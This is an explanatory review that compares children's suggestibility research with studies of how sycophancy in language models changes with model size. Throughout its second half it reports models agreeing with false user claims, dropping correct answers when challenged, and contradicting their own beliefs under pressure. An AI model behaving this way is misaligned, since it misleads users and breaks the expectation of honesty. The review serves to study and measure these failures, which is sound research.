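# Whether deference in language models changes with scale as human suggestibility changes with age

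## Suggestibility, deference and the human age trend

Suggestibility is how much a person's memory or report of an event can be changed by what others say or imply. Psychologists have studied it in children since about 1900, largely because courts need to know how far to trust a child witness. Most experiments have found that young children accept false suggestions more readily than older children and adults do. Language models sometimes behave in a way that looks similar, going along with a false statement because a user has made it.

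Around 1910 the Belgian psychologist J. Varendonck was an expert witness in a murder trial that involved the testimony of two children, and he wanted to show how easily questions could shape such testimony. He asked his own pupils to describe the person who had come up to him that morning in the school yard, although nobody had. Seventeen of the 22 children described the visitor, with a name and the colour of his clothes, as Ceci and Bruck recount in *Suggestibility of the Child Witness* (1993). For a comparable case in a language model, suppose that a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia and it correctly answers Canberra. The user replies that it is surely Sydney, and the chatbot apologises and agrees. These children had seen no stranger, and the chatbot had just given the correct city, but they all went along with what someone else said.

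Children grow out of suggestibility, at least in part. This trend can help predict whether language models become less deferential as they get larger only to the extent that the two cases share causes. One reason to compare them is that a larger model usually has more knowledge than a small one, as an adult has more than a child.

### What the terms cover

Ceci and Bruck define suggestibility broadly, as the degree to which social and psychological factors can influence how children encode, store, retrieve and report events. An older, narrower definition covers only information that a person receives after the event and unknowingly incorporates into the memory. The broad definition also covers suggestions made before the event and the effects of social pressure, including cases where a child knows what happened but says something else. Hritz, Royer and colleagues point out in *Children's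 suggestibility research* (2015) that the word "reporting" is important because a child under pressure can misreport an experience while the memory stays intact.

Compliance is going along with a suggestion in public without believing it. The psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson ties it to some immediate gain, typically pleasing the questioner or avoiding a confrontation. Compliance and changed belief can produce the same words from a child. Hritz and colleagues argue that a child who knowingly says something false may still be open to persuasion, but once a suggestion has become part of the memory, the memory cannot, in theory, be repaired.

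In language models, deference is the umbrella term for giving way to what a user or a prompt asserts. One form is sycophancy, in which the model shifts its answer towards the user's stated view at the expense of accuracy. Another is premise acceptance, in which the model answers a question as if a false assumption in it were true. A third is capitulation, in which the model drops an answer it has already given because the other party objects, as the chatbot did with Canberra.

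Psychologists have long studied premise acceptance in children. In 1900 the French psychologist Alfred Binet showed children a button glued to a board and later asked some of them what colour thread attached it, although there was no thread. Of the methods he tried, questions of this kind produced the least accurate answers, and simply asking the children to write down what they had seen produced the most accurate. Researchers now ask language models questions with the same structure.

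A comparison with childhood also has to separate a model's scale from its post-training. Scale is the model's size in parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned. Developers first train a base model only to predict text, using a very large body of writing. Post-training then turns it into an assistant by training it further on instructions and on preferences between better and worse answers. A child's memory, schooling, social experience and brain all develop with age, and nobody can give a four-year-old an adult's memory while leaving the rest alone. Developers can come close to isolating one factor in a model. They can enlarge it and keep the post-training the same, or change the post-training and keep the size. For a model, unlike a child, "larger" and "more mature" are therefore separate ideas.

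### How psychologists measure suggestibility

The standard laboratory method is the misinformation procedure, which Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues introduced in the 1970s. It has three stages:

1. Participants witness an event, for instance a scene in which a man holds a hammer while drinking a cola.
2. They receive information about the event that is wrong in some detail, such as a remark that the man was holding a wrench.
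3. They take a memory test, which includes the question of whether the man held a hammer or a wrench.

Unaltered details, such as the cola, serve as the control. A participant with a poor memory will make mistakes on both kinds of detail, so the effect of the suggestion is how much higher the error rate is for the hammer than for the control details. Otgaar, Howe and colleagues (2016) report in *The Malleability of Developmental Trends in Neutral and Negative Memory Illusions* that about 30% of participants falsely remember the suggested detail.

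Many studies with children shorten the procedure by putting the false detail in the test question itself. Wrong answers are then harder to interpret, because a child may say yes to a leading question and still remember the event correctly. In one such study, Cohen and Harnick showed a short film of a minor theft to college students and children aged 9 and 12. The youngest did worst on misleading questions immediately afterwards, but a week later the experimenters found no reliable age difference and concluded that the younger children had knowingly gone along with the questioner. Ceci and Bruck doubt this conclusion, because each cell of the later analysis held only three people and the error rates still fell with age, from 51% to 33% to 22%.

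The Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale measures how suggestible a person is under questioning. The examiner reads a short story aloud and asks the person to recall everything they can, usually immediately and again about 50 minutes later. The examiner then asks 20 questions, 15 of them misleading. The Yield score is the number of misleading questions the person goes along with. Next, the examiner says some of the answers were wrong and asks all 20 questions again. The Shift score is the number of answers that change. Changes for the better also count, so a high Shift score means that the person changes answers when criticized, whether or not the answers improve.

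These two scores are useful for comparison with language models because Yield is close to premise acceptance and Shift is close to capitulation. *Suggestibility in an adolescent and young adult sample* (Ryan, 2006) describes the usual reading, in which Yield reflects mainly memory and Shift mainly social pressure, but adds that both scores mix the two. They may be more mixed than the labels imply, since a child may accept a leading question just to be polite. *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility* (2024) reports on 454 Italian pupils aged 10 to 15 who also filled in a questionnaire about their tendency to comply. Compliance shared 25% of its variance with Yield and only 4% with Shift. In the questionnaire's original validation study, which tested adults, compliance was more strongly linked to Shift.

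### The record from early childhood

In their 1993 review, Ceci and Bruck collected the studies that had compared preschoolers with older children or adults. Preschoolers were the most suggestible group in 15 of the 18 studies, or 83%. This count doesn't show how large the differences were, and it leaves out one study with the opposite result, on the ground that its questions were not suggestive in the usual sense. But Ceci and Bruck think 83% is probably too low, because small samples and insensitive tests can hide a real difference. One of the three exceptions used a single leading question, and every age group got it right about half the time, as they would by guessing.

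Eight of the 18 entries come from work by Gail Goodman and her co-workers, who were better known for stressing how well children resist suggestion. For example, in their study of girls' memories of a medical examination, 7-year-olds never falsely reported abuse in reply to suggestive questions, and 5-year-olds did so 3 times in 215. But when Ceci and Bruck looked at all the questions together, they almost always found an age difference in the group's studies. The age trend is more believable because it appears in data from researchers who were emphasising something else.

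By 2016, Otgaar and colleagues had found 29 articles on age and the misinformation effect. In 26 of them, younger participants were more suggestible on at least one measure. Two reported the reverse on some measure, and seven reported no difference on some measure (a few articles belong to two of these groups). Most of the articles compared children with other children. Only eight included adults or college students, and five of those found that younger participants were more suggestible. There is therefore much less evidence that suggestibility falls between later childhood and adulthood than that it falls between preschool and school age.

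A more recent meta-analysis, *The younger, the more susceptible to suggestion*, pools 12 studies, with 1,938 participants, that compared adults with children and adolescents between 5 and 15. The children and adolescents were more suggestible than the adults, and the gap narrowed gradually with age. Studies that used more suggested items also found more suggestibility, so a test with only one or two items can easily miss the effect.

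### The Sam Stone experiment

*The Effects of Stereotypes and Suggestions on Preschoolers' Reports* (Leichtman and Ceci, 1995) describes the best-known demonstration of suggestibility in preschoolers. A stranger called Sam Stone visited 176 children aged 3 to 6 in eight day-care classrooms. He said hello, remarked that the story the teacher was reading was one of his favourites, walked around the room, waved and left. The visit took about two minutes, and he did not touch a book or a teddy bear.

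The groups differed in what the children heard before and after the visit. In the control condition, interviewers asked neutral questions once a week for four weeks. In the stereotype condition, research assistants spent the month before the visit telling the children 12 stories about Sam Stone, a kind man who kept breaking things by accident. In the suggestion condition, the children heard no stories, but in each of the four interviews the interviewers spoke as if he had ripped a book and dirtied a bear, asking, for example, whether he had got the bear dirty on purpose or by accident. The last group had both the stories and the suggestive interviews.

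Ten weeks after the visit, a new interviewer asked every child for a free account and then asked about the book and the bear. If children said that something had happened to the book or the bear, the interviewer asked whether they had seen it themselves, and gently challenged those who said yes ("You didn't really see him do this, did you?").

| Condition | False claim in free account, ages 5–6 | False claim in free account, ages 3–4 | False claim when asked, ages 3–4 | "Saw it", ages 3–4 | Kept to it when challenged, ages 3–4 |
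|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0% | 0% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Stereotype | 0% | 0% | 37% | 18% | 10% |
| Suggestion | 14% | 21% | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| Both | 30% | 46% | 72% | 44% | 21% |

The older children did better throughout. In the suggestion condition, 38% of their answers about the book and bear were false, compared with 53% of the younger children's. In the stereotype condition, they made roughly half as many errors as the younger children. Across all conditions, the older children were 86% accurate and the younger children were 72% accurate.

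Much of the error in the table disappears under follow-up questioning. Among the younger children given both stories and suggestions, 72% of answers blamed Sam Stone at first, but only 21% still did after two follow-up questions. Much of what looks like false memory was therefore something less firm, perhaps hearsay or a wish to be helpful. The remaining 21% is harder to explain this way. Some children added details that no interviewer had supplied, such as Sam Stone soaking the bear in hot water before smearing it with a crayon. When Leichtman and Ceci showed videotapes of three of the children to 119 researchers and clinicians who worked on children's testimony, the audience rated the least accurate child as the most credible and the wholly accurate child as the least credible.

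Leichtman and Ceci assigned whole classrooms to conditions to stop classmates from discussing the study with each other. This weakens the design because, with eight classrooms and four conditions, an unusual class could have shifted the results for its condition. The steady rise from one condition to the next makes it unlikely that unusual classes explain much of the difference.

### Older children, adolescents and adults

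Changes in suggestibility after the preschool years are easiest to see on the Gudjonsson scale. Gudjonsson, Vagni and colleagues (2016) gave it to 1,183 Italian schoolchildren for *Age and memory related changes in children's immediate and delayed suggestibility*. The average scores were as follows.

| Age | Story details recalled (of 40) | Yield (of 15) | Shift (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–9 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
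| 10–12 | 15.3 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| 13–16 | 16.2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |

Yield drops by 1.6 points from the youngest band to the middle one, but by only 0.4 from the middle to the oldest. Shift falls at almost the same pace throughout. Both drops are small compared with the differences among children of the same age. The standard deviation is around 3 points on both scores, so many 8-year-olds resist suggestion better than many 14-year-olds. Age band explained about 4% of the variance in each score. Children's recall of the story predicted yielding better than age did, although age still added a little to the prediction after Gudjonsson and colleagues controlled for recall.

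A week later, they also asked the children to retell the story and counted the false details from the questions that the children repeated. Children in every age band averaged fewer than one, and age did not predict the number after controlling for memory and IQ. The age trend on this scale therefore mostly reflects how children answer, and is little evidence of what they come to believe. The scale is still useful for a comparison with language models, because studies of deference also record answers, usually within the same conversation.

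Yield levelling off while Shift keeps falling fits most of what psychologists know about adolescents and adults. *Interrogative suggestibility in children and its relationship with memory and vocabulary* reports that Yield fell with age among 160 children between 6 and 12, who as a group scored higher than adults. The gap on leading questions seems to close after that. In *Interrogative suggestibility and delinquent boys*, 31 boys aged 11 to 16 gave in to such questions no more than young adults did, until the examiner criticised their performance. *Interrogative suggestibility in an adolescent forensic population* (1995) compared 65 juvenile offenders with 60 adult offenders of similar IQ and memory, and also found that the juveniles shifted more than the adults did but yielded no more.

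Delinquent boys may not be typical adolescents. Ryan tested an ordinary sample and found that young adults yielded less than adolescents. She used a newer scale, with a video of two crimes and 50 misleading questions instead of the Gudjonsson scale's story and 15 misleading questions. She also mentions an unpublished study that found no differences on the Gudjonsson scale between the ages of 12 and 26. Most likely, resistance to leading questions is nearly at adult levels by about 12, with a small later improvement that only a long test can detect, and resistance to criticism takes longer to mature.

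The trend comes mainly from the preschool years. In a study by Goodman and Aman, 3-year-olds answered 24% of misleading questions about abuse wrongly and 5-year-olds 3%, a steeper fall in two years than any in the Gudjonsson norms. Those norms begin at seven, because younger children struggle with the test, and by then much of the improvement may be over. If the human curve is used as a forecast, a model that resembles a 3-year-old should improve quickly as it grows, while one that resembles a 13-year-old should barely change on leading questions. The human data can't show which of the two a given model resembles.

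Suggestibility does not fall to zero with age. The 13- to 16-year-olds in the Italian sample went along with 6 misleading questions out of 15, and the misinformation effect is highly reliable in adults. Ceci and Bruck call the greater vulnerability of children only a matter of degree.

### Why children improve

Gudjonsson and colleagues attribute the fall in suggestibility to a combination of causes cited throughout the literature, and each may have a counterpart in a language model.

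- **Memory strength.** Older children form firmer memories of an event, which leave a false suggestion less room. The counterpart would be how strongly a model prefers the correct answer before anyone disputes it.
- **Social motivation.** Young children are readier to please an adult or to treat the adult as the one who knows, and they find it harder to stand their ground against a challenge such as cross-examination. A model has no childhood among adults, but post-training may reward it for agreeing with people.
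- **Metacognition.** This is the monitoring of one's own knowledge, including how sure one is and whether one knows at all. It includes source monitoring, which means keeping track of where a belief came from, such as seeing an event or being told of it. For a model, the question is whether it can tell a fact that it has learned from a claim that a user has just made.

If these were the only causes, and all of them strengthened with scale, larger models ought to defer less. But knowledge can also make memory errors more likely. Rosendaul, Su and Ceci (2023), in *Normative developmental vs. reverse developmental trends in memory distortion*, review developmental reversals, which are memory errors that become more common between childhood and adulthood. They arise when a false detail fits what the older person already knows.

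## How sycophancy changes with model size

Larger assistants are usually harder to talk out of a correct answer than small ones, though most of the improvement comes below about 10 billion parameters. On questions of opinion, early studies found the opposite trend, with larger models siding with the user more often. Researchers call both behaviors sycophancy, which makes the research look more contradictory than it is. Studies still disagree somewhat when facts and opinions are considered separately, and the differences seem to depend more on a model's family and training than on its size.

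### Early tests of opinion

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022), a much-cited paper from the AI company Anthropic, gave an early measurement of how sycophancy changes with model size. Each test question opened with a short biography of an invented user who stated a view, such as a researcher who disagrees that most work in her field is on the wrong track. The model then chose between two options, agreeing or disagreeing with the same claim. The topics were politics, philosophy and research on language processing, so neither option was correct, and a model that ignored the biography would match the user about half the time. The match rate rose steeply with size, up to the largest model at 52 billion parameters (52B). It hardly changed with the amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards the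 answers people prefer, and even models with none of this training showed the trend. Perez and colleagues thought that base models might learn to agree from internet discussions between people with similar views.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, put the same kinds of question to Google's PaLM base models, from 8B to 540B, and to Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM after instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions). Among the base models, sycophancy rose by 19.8% from 8B to 62B and by a further 10.0% from 62B to 540B. Instruction tuning raised it by 26.0% in the 8B model, more than making the base model nearly eight times bigger did. When the researchers deleted the user's opinion, the models did not favour the answers that would have matched it.

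Wei and colleagues saw no clear reason for this effect of size, but they suggested in a footnote that larger models may be better at identifying which option matches the user's opinion. A small model that can't connect Alice's biography with option B will score about 50% whatever its training has rewarded. Part of the rise may therefore come from better reading comprehension, which would make these tests a poor measure of how readily a model defers once it has identified the user's opinion.

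In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist reran the language-processing questions on OpenAI's models and got a different result. The base model davinci, with 175B parameters, gave the user's answer an average probability of 53.7%, and the newer davinci-002 gave it 53.5%. Smaller base models were no less sycophantic. An OpenAI employee who read the post reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. Some post-trained models were clearly sycophantic. The model text-davinci-001 was much less sycophantic than text-davinci-002, although both had 175B parameters and were fine-tuned by the same method. The difference probably came from the examples OpenAI used for fine-tuning.

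Readers of the post proposed several explanations for the conflict with Perez and colleagues:

- Perez and colleagues had counted how often the matching option was the more probable one, while nostalgebraist had averaged the probabilities. Recalculating the results their way changed very little.
- The original prompts ended with the words "I believe the best answer is". Adding them moved davinci up to 56.7% and davinci-002 down to 52.6%.
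- Anthropic's supposed base models might already have had some training as assistants. Perez said that they had not.

The remaining explanation is the text each developer used to train its models, since people agree with each other on some websites and argue on others. PaLM's base models also became more sycophantic with size, so Anthropic's result was not unique. Post-training therefore can't fully explain the early trend, although it had a large effect wherever researchers could isolate it.

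### Questions with a right answer

*When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (Ranaldi and Pucci, 2023) tested the same models on both opinions and facts. The main set consisted of post-trained models: Meta's Llama-2-chat at 7B, 13B and 70B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and two Mistral models. On the opinion questions, larger models agreed with the user more often than smaller ones in the same family. On the factual questions, which covered common sense and arithmetic, the user gave an answer, said they believed it was right and asked whether the model agreed. When the user was wrong, the 7B models from Meta and Mistral agreed more often than the larger models did. As Llama-2 grows, then, it agrees more on opinions and less on false statements of fact, so a single measure of sycophancy would average two opposite trends.

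The small models followed wrong hints on factual questions partly because they didn't know the answers. When Ranaldi and Pucci repeated the test on questions that the models generally answered correctly without a hint, the models agreed with wrong hints far less often. A model that doesn't know the answer has no correct answer to give up, so most later studies count only questions that the model first gets right.

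Ranaldi and Pucci also tried the opinion questions on Falcon (7B to 180B) and Orca2 (7B and 13B), which had not been trained on human preferences. These models mostly disagreed with the user, and size made no substantial difference. Ranaldi and Pucci concluded that larger models learn more sycophancy from preference training. This would explain the results for Llama-2 and Falcon, but not for PaLM, whose base models became more sycophantic with size without preference training.

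A model that can identify a false claim may still agree with it when a user endorses it. Wei and colleagues wrote 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, and asked Flan-PaLM models of different sizes whether they agreed with them. All but the smallest model rejected nearly every sum. When the user claimed to be a professor of mathematics and endorsed the sum, models of every size, including the one with 540B parameters, tended to agree with it.

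Wei and colleagues then briefly trained the models further on claims whose truth had nothing to do with the user's opinion. The larger models went back to rejecting almost all the false sums, even though the new training data contained no mathematics. The 8B model began to agree with every false sum, probably because it couldn't tell which of the training claims were true. Size did not prevent sycophancy in these models, but it seemed to determine whether training could remove it.

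Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, found a similar pattern for capitulation. They asked Llama-2-chat factual, mathematical and multiple-choice questions, replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and then asked for a final answer. The 7B model kept 21% of its correct answers, the 13B model 19% and the 70B model 24%. Mistral's 7B model kept 64%, so switching families helped far more than a tenfold increase in size. Chen and colleagues then retrained the small set of components most responsible for the apologies, using conversations in which the model kept its correct answers. Afterwards, the three Llama-2 models kept 80%, 87% and 91%. A benefit of size appeared only after this training, and three models are too few to show that this is general.

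### Holding a position over several turns

In 2023 and 2024, most tests of sycophancy used a single prompt or a single objection. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, a set of 500 conversations in which the user keeps up the pressure for five turns, and tested 17 models from six families. In the debates, the model is told to defend a position on a topic such as hydroelectric power, and the user says four times that they disagree, without giving reasons. In another set, the user asks a question that assumes a stereotype, then defends the stereotype with personal experience, other people's experience and supposed studies. Larger models did somewhat better on a third set, which contains questions with false premises.

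GPT-4o judged the answers. The main measure, Turn of Flip, is the average number of turns before the model gives way. Number of Flip counts how often it changes sides. The results for the two post-trained families with several sizes were as follows.

| Model | Debates: turns held (of 5) | Debates: changes of side | Stereotypes: turns held (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 2.63 | 0.72 |
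| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.65 | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.90 | 0.02 | 1.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.44 | 1.94 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.85 | 0.08 | 1.39 |

In the debates, larger models hold their positions much better than smaller ones. This seems to contradict the early studies, which also tested matters of opinion. The difference is that the debating models had instructions to defend a position, and larger models generally follow instructions better. In the earlier tests, the only position in the prompt was the user's. The stereotype tests are closer to ordinary use because nobody tells the model what to defend, and in those even the 72B model held out for little more than one turn.

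Hong and colleagues also compared post-trained models with their base versions, using sample conversations to prompt the base models to answer like assistants. In debates where a model had started on its assigned side, they checked whether it kept that position after one objection. The 8B Llama base model did so in 94% of cases and the post-trained version in 45%. For the 7B Qwen, the figures were 71% and 15%. Post-training made these small models more deferential in this test, but not the models of 70B and above. At that size, the base and post-trained versions of Llama kept their position in 100% and 99% of cases, and those of Qwen in 89% and 100%. The base models may look firmer than they are, because they tended to repeat themselves from one turn to the next, which counts as keeping a position.

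Training a model to reason at length before it answers also helped. DeepSeek-r1, a reasoning model, lasted 2.72 turns against stereotypes, compared with 1.99 for DeepSeek-v3, which is the same size but lacks that training. Reasoning models that gave way usually did so gradually, after setting out arguments and context, while ordinary chat models tended to accept the user's assumption at once.

### Newer models, and models beyond 70B

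*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of sycophancy on factual questions. It covers about 42,000 short questions and 14 post-trained models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Most had between 1B and 70B parameters, and two Llama 4 models were larger but used only part of their network at a time. Each question appeared alone, with a correct suggestion from the user and with a wrong one, in 21 wordings. On average, a wrong suggestion turned about a fifth of the initially correct answers into wrong ones. This share fell with model size, mostly between 1B and 10B parameters, then levelled off.

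Seo and colleagues also looked at questions that the models had first answered wrongly. In most model families, though not Mistral, larger models were more likely to accept a correct suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, larger models were no better at finding the right answer themselves. Larger models therefore seem to be more selective about which suggestions they accept, not just more resistant to suggestions in general. A measure that counted every change of answer as sycophancy would not detect this selectivity.

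Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026), in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, tested models with more than 70B parameters on questions from medical exams. They recorded which questions a model answered correctly, then added "I think the correct answer is x" for each wrong option in turn. The flip rate is the share of initially correct answers that changed to the suggested wrong one.

| Qwen3 size | Flip rate | Llama 3 size | Flip rate |
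|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 28% | 1B | 61% |
| 4B | 31% | 3B | 19% |
| 8B | 25% | 8B | 23% |
| 14B | 11% | 70B | 23% |
| 32B | 11% | | |

A separate series of Qwen3 models, post-trained to answer without long reasoning, fell from 21% at 4B to 13% at 30B, but only to 12% at 235B, another eightfold increase in size. Llama 3 improved greatly from 1B to 3B but not after that, even though its exam accuracy rose from 56% at 3B to 84% at 70B.

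This comparison is slightly biased against larger models. A model's flip rate covers only the questions it first got right. For a 70B model, these include many hard questions that a 3B model got wrong, and the larger model may be less certain of those answers. On a fixed set of questions that both models could answer, the 70B model might well have flipped less often than the 3B one. But the same bias applied to Qwen3, which still improved up to 14B, so it can't explain why the two families differ.

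The level of pressure also changes the trend. When the user claimed to be a medical expert, the flip rate rose from 25% to 50% for the 8B Qwen3 model and from 11% to 42% for the 14B model. The gap between them shrank from 14 percentage points to 8. Any size at which models become "resistant" therefore applies only to a particular kind of suggestion.

Among the largest models, size predicted sycophancy poorly. Christophe and colleagues scored these models with a version of the flip rate that subtracts an estimate of random switching. With a plain suggestion, Mistral Large 3 (675B parameters) scored 0.10 and OpenAI's much smaller GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.00. When the suggestion came from a claimed expert, they scored 0.31 and 0.05.

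Larger models are not always less sycophantic on factual questions. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) reports that stronger models followed wrong hints on hard arithmetic more often than a weaker model did.

### Size trends in related behaviours

Some widely quoted figures on model size and sycophancy measure something other than deference. The strongest correlation comes from *SycoPhantasy* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026), which tested six post-trained models that process both images and text and have 450 million to 8 billion parameters. Each model rated how well computer-generated portraits of fantasy characters matched their written descriptions, and explained its ratings. The study counted a rating as sycophantic if it was high but the explanation mentioned few of the described features. The rate of sycophantic ratings fell from 22.3% in the smallest model to 6.0%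 in one of the 7B models, and its correlation with the logarithm of model size was −0.96.

This figure depends heavily on the smallest model. Among the other five, the correlation is about −0.71, which could easily arise by chance with so few models. The two 7B models also differed widely, at 10.5% and 6.0%. More fundamentally, the user in this test expressed no view, so the models had nothing to defer to. Some small models in the study gave generous ratings without good evidence, which may be related to sycophancy but is not the same behaviour.

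Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, measured how far a model's judgement depends on the wording of the request. They gave nine openly available models, from 3B to 70B, thousands of personal dilemmas and one-sided statements. Each came in eight versions, including one where the user sounds confident and one where the user asks for reassurance. The score is the average chance that two versions of an item get different verdicts. On the one-sided statements, the 3B Llama scored 0.234, so about 23% of the pairs disagreed. The 70B Llama had the lowest average score, but models of similar size, between 7B and 14B, varied widely. Because a model that sides with the user every time also scores zero, the study can't show whether larger models agree with users less.

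*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the belief it expresses when questioned neutrally. Across 27 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with factual accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Compute is not the same as size, since developers can also use it to train a small model on more text, and the models differed in generation and post-training too. The pressure is also not always a user's opinion. Even so, these results are a reason not to assume that a model with more knowledge will be more likely to state it.

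### How far the conflict can be resolved

The following table sorts the results on sycophancy itself by the kind of question. "Both" means that the researchers tested base and post-trained models.

| Study | Test | Models | Post-trained | Agreement with the user as size grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | Opinion, one prompt | Anthropic, up to 52B | Both | Rises |
| Wei and colleagues | Opinion, one prompt | PaLM, 8B–540B | Both | Rises |
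| Ranaldi and Pucci | Opinion, one prompt | Llama-2, 7B–70B | Yes | Rises |
| Ranaldi and Pucci | Opinion, one prompt | Falcon, 7B–180B | Not on preferences | Little change |
| nostalgebraist | Opinion, one prompt | OpenAI, up to 175B and GPT-4 | No | Little change |
| Hong and colleagues | Assigned position, conversation | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, 7B–72B | Yes | Falls |
| Wei and colleagues | False sums, one prompt | Flan-PaLM, 8B–540B | Yes | High at every size |
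| Ranaldi and Pucci | Fact, one prompt | Llama-2, 7B–70B | Yes | Falls |
| Chen and colleagues | Fact, conversation | Llama-2, 7B–70B | Yes | Little change |
| Seo and colleagues | Fact, one prompt | Four families, 1B–70B and Llama 4 | Yes | Falls, then levels off |
| Christophe and colleagues | Fact, one prompt | Qwen3, 1.7B–235B | Yes | Falls, then levels off |
| Christophe and colleagues | Fact, one prompt | Llama 3, 1B–70B | Yes | Falls to 3B, then levels off |

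The sharpest conflict between the studies disappears when opinion questions are separated from factual ones. In the table, agreement rises with size only on opinion questions where the model had no position of its own. Where the model had a correct answer or an assigned position to defend, larger models in these studies did better than smaller ones or about as well. The exception is hard arithmetic, where the stronger models followed wrong hints more often. The general pattern fits the idea that larger models hold more firmly to what they know, which helps only when there is a known answer. It also fits Wei and colleagues' suggestion that larger models are better at detecting what the user thinks, since on an opinion question the model has no answer of its own to weigh against the user's view.

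The difference between single prompts and conversations explains much less. Llama-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 were all post-trained models tested in conversation, but when a user objected, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 improved greatly with size and Llama-2 did not. The difference between base and post-trained models helps explain the results for Falcon and Llama-2, but the results for base models still conflict, because PaLM's became more sycophantic with size and OpenAI's did not.

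The remaining differences are mostly between model families, and preference training is an obvious possible cause. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophancy grew steadily with the number of examples in which a model learned to prefer one answer over another. It took at least 75,000 examples to reach the level of the fully trained model. Two models of equal size can therefore differ in sycophancy simply because one had more of this training. Few developers keep post-training constant across sizes and publish the details, so most comparisons within a family don't isolate the effect of size. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also calls the scale trends "setting dependent" and lists model family, preference data and test design as possible confounds.

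The evidence on opinions is also older than the evidence on facts. The rising trends come from models from 2022 and 2023, and developers have since changed their post-training considerably. Current models still agree when they should not. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on claims that called for correction or qualification, including moral claims and users' beliefs about themselves. Placing a profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. But this is an effect of context, and it does not show whether larger current models agree more than smaller ones from the same family.

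The factual results are the relevant ones to compare with children's, because standard suggestibility tests also have a right answer that the child can abandon. The rise in agreement on opinions therefore doesn't contradict the human age trend. On facts, both children and models improve quickly at first and then level off. Children's acceptance of leading questions levels off by about age 12, and models' acceptance of wrong suggestions levels off somewhere between 3B and 14B parameters. This similarity is weak evidence of a shared cause, since many things that improve with growth improve fastest at the start. The model families also level off at very different rates of flipping, with the larger Llama 3 models flipping about twice as often as Qwen3 models of 14B and above.

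## Memory strength: how firmly the answer is held

If children resist suggestion better with age for the same reason that language models resist it better with size, the most likely reason is that both come to hold the correct answer more firmly. Psychologists have tested this idea in children by strengthening some memories and leaving others weak. Researchers can measure how strongly a model prefers the correct answer before anyone disputes it. The results for models support part of the comparison with children, but post-training strengthens that preference more than size does.

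### Trace-strength theory

A memory trace is the record a person forms of an event. It includes features of how things looked, such as shape and size, and of what they meant, such as an object's name. According to trace-strength theory, a later suggestion damages the trace more when these features are only loosely linked. A strong memory keeps more of the original details than a weak one, and those details are more closely linked to one another and to what the person already knows.

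Ceci and Bruck describe two ways in which a suggestion can override a weak memory. If a person saw a man holding a hammer and someone later mentions a wrench, the suggestion may overwrite part of the memory, so that the wrench replaces the hammer. Or the memory of the hammer may survive but fail to come to mind when the wrench is mentioned. The person then stores the wrench as a second memory and later recalls it instead, because the memory of the hammer is weak. A good reminder could bring back the hammer in the second case but not in the first.

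The theory predicts an age trend because young children usually form weaker memories. They also store more of an event's exact surface details and less of its gist, and those details fade sooner. But even a young child should be hard to mislead about something very familiar from repetition, such as their own name.

If older children resist misleading questions better because their memories are stronger, their advantage should shrink as those memories fade. Ornstein, Gordon and Larus asked 3- and 6-year-olds misleading questions about a medical examination. The 6-year-olds resisted better on the same day and a week later, but after three weeks the difference was no longer reliable, because the older children's accuracy had dropped so much. Delay doesn't always reduce the age difference, though. Poole found that a delay of nearly two years harmed 4-year-olds' memories more than those of older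 children and adults.

Children with weak memories may also accept suggestions for a simpler reason, to fill gaps in what they remember. A child who has forgotten what the man was holding may say "wrench" just to have an answer, and then the suggestion hasn't changed a memory. Several researchers have found that children with poorer memories of an event are more suggestible about it, but as Ceci and Bruck point out, this correlation fits gap-filling as well as it fits damage to memory.

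### Making a memory stronger

A better test is to change the strength of a memory and see whether suggestibility changes too. Pezdek and Roe (1995), in *The Effect of Memory Trace Strength on Suggestibility*, did this with children aged 4 and 10. The children watched a series of slides that included four target slides, some shown once and some twice. A story about the slides then gave false information about two of the targets, with the other two as controls. The children then took a three-option recognition test.

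Pezdek and Roe scored the test with d′, which measures how well a person distinguishes what they saw from what they did not. In both 4-year-olds and 10-year-olds, false information lowered the score more for slides the children had seen once than for slides they had seen twice. This suggests that memory strength protects children of both ages in the same way.

This experiment shows that memory strength affects suggestibility, but not that it explains the age trend, because strength varied within each age group and both groups benefited from the second viewing. The result also does not separate memory from compliance, since a child who has seen a slide twice may have a memory that is harder to alter or may be more willing to contradict the story.

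Repeating an event can strengthen memory for the details that recur while making children more suggestible about the details that change. Connolly (1996), in *The Influence of Postevent Misinformation on Children's Reports of a Unique Event*, gave children aged 4, 6 and 8 either one play session or four similar ones on consecutive days. Some details stayed the same in every session and others changed. Three days later the children heard false suggestions about the last session, and the day after that they answered questions about it. Children who had four sessions made fewer errors than children who had one on details that stayed the same, but they went along with false suggestions more often on details that changed. Preschoolers made more errors overall, but the effect of repetition did not depend on age.

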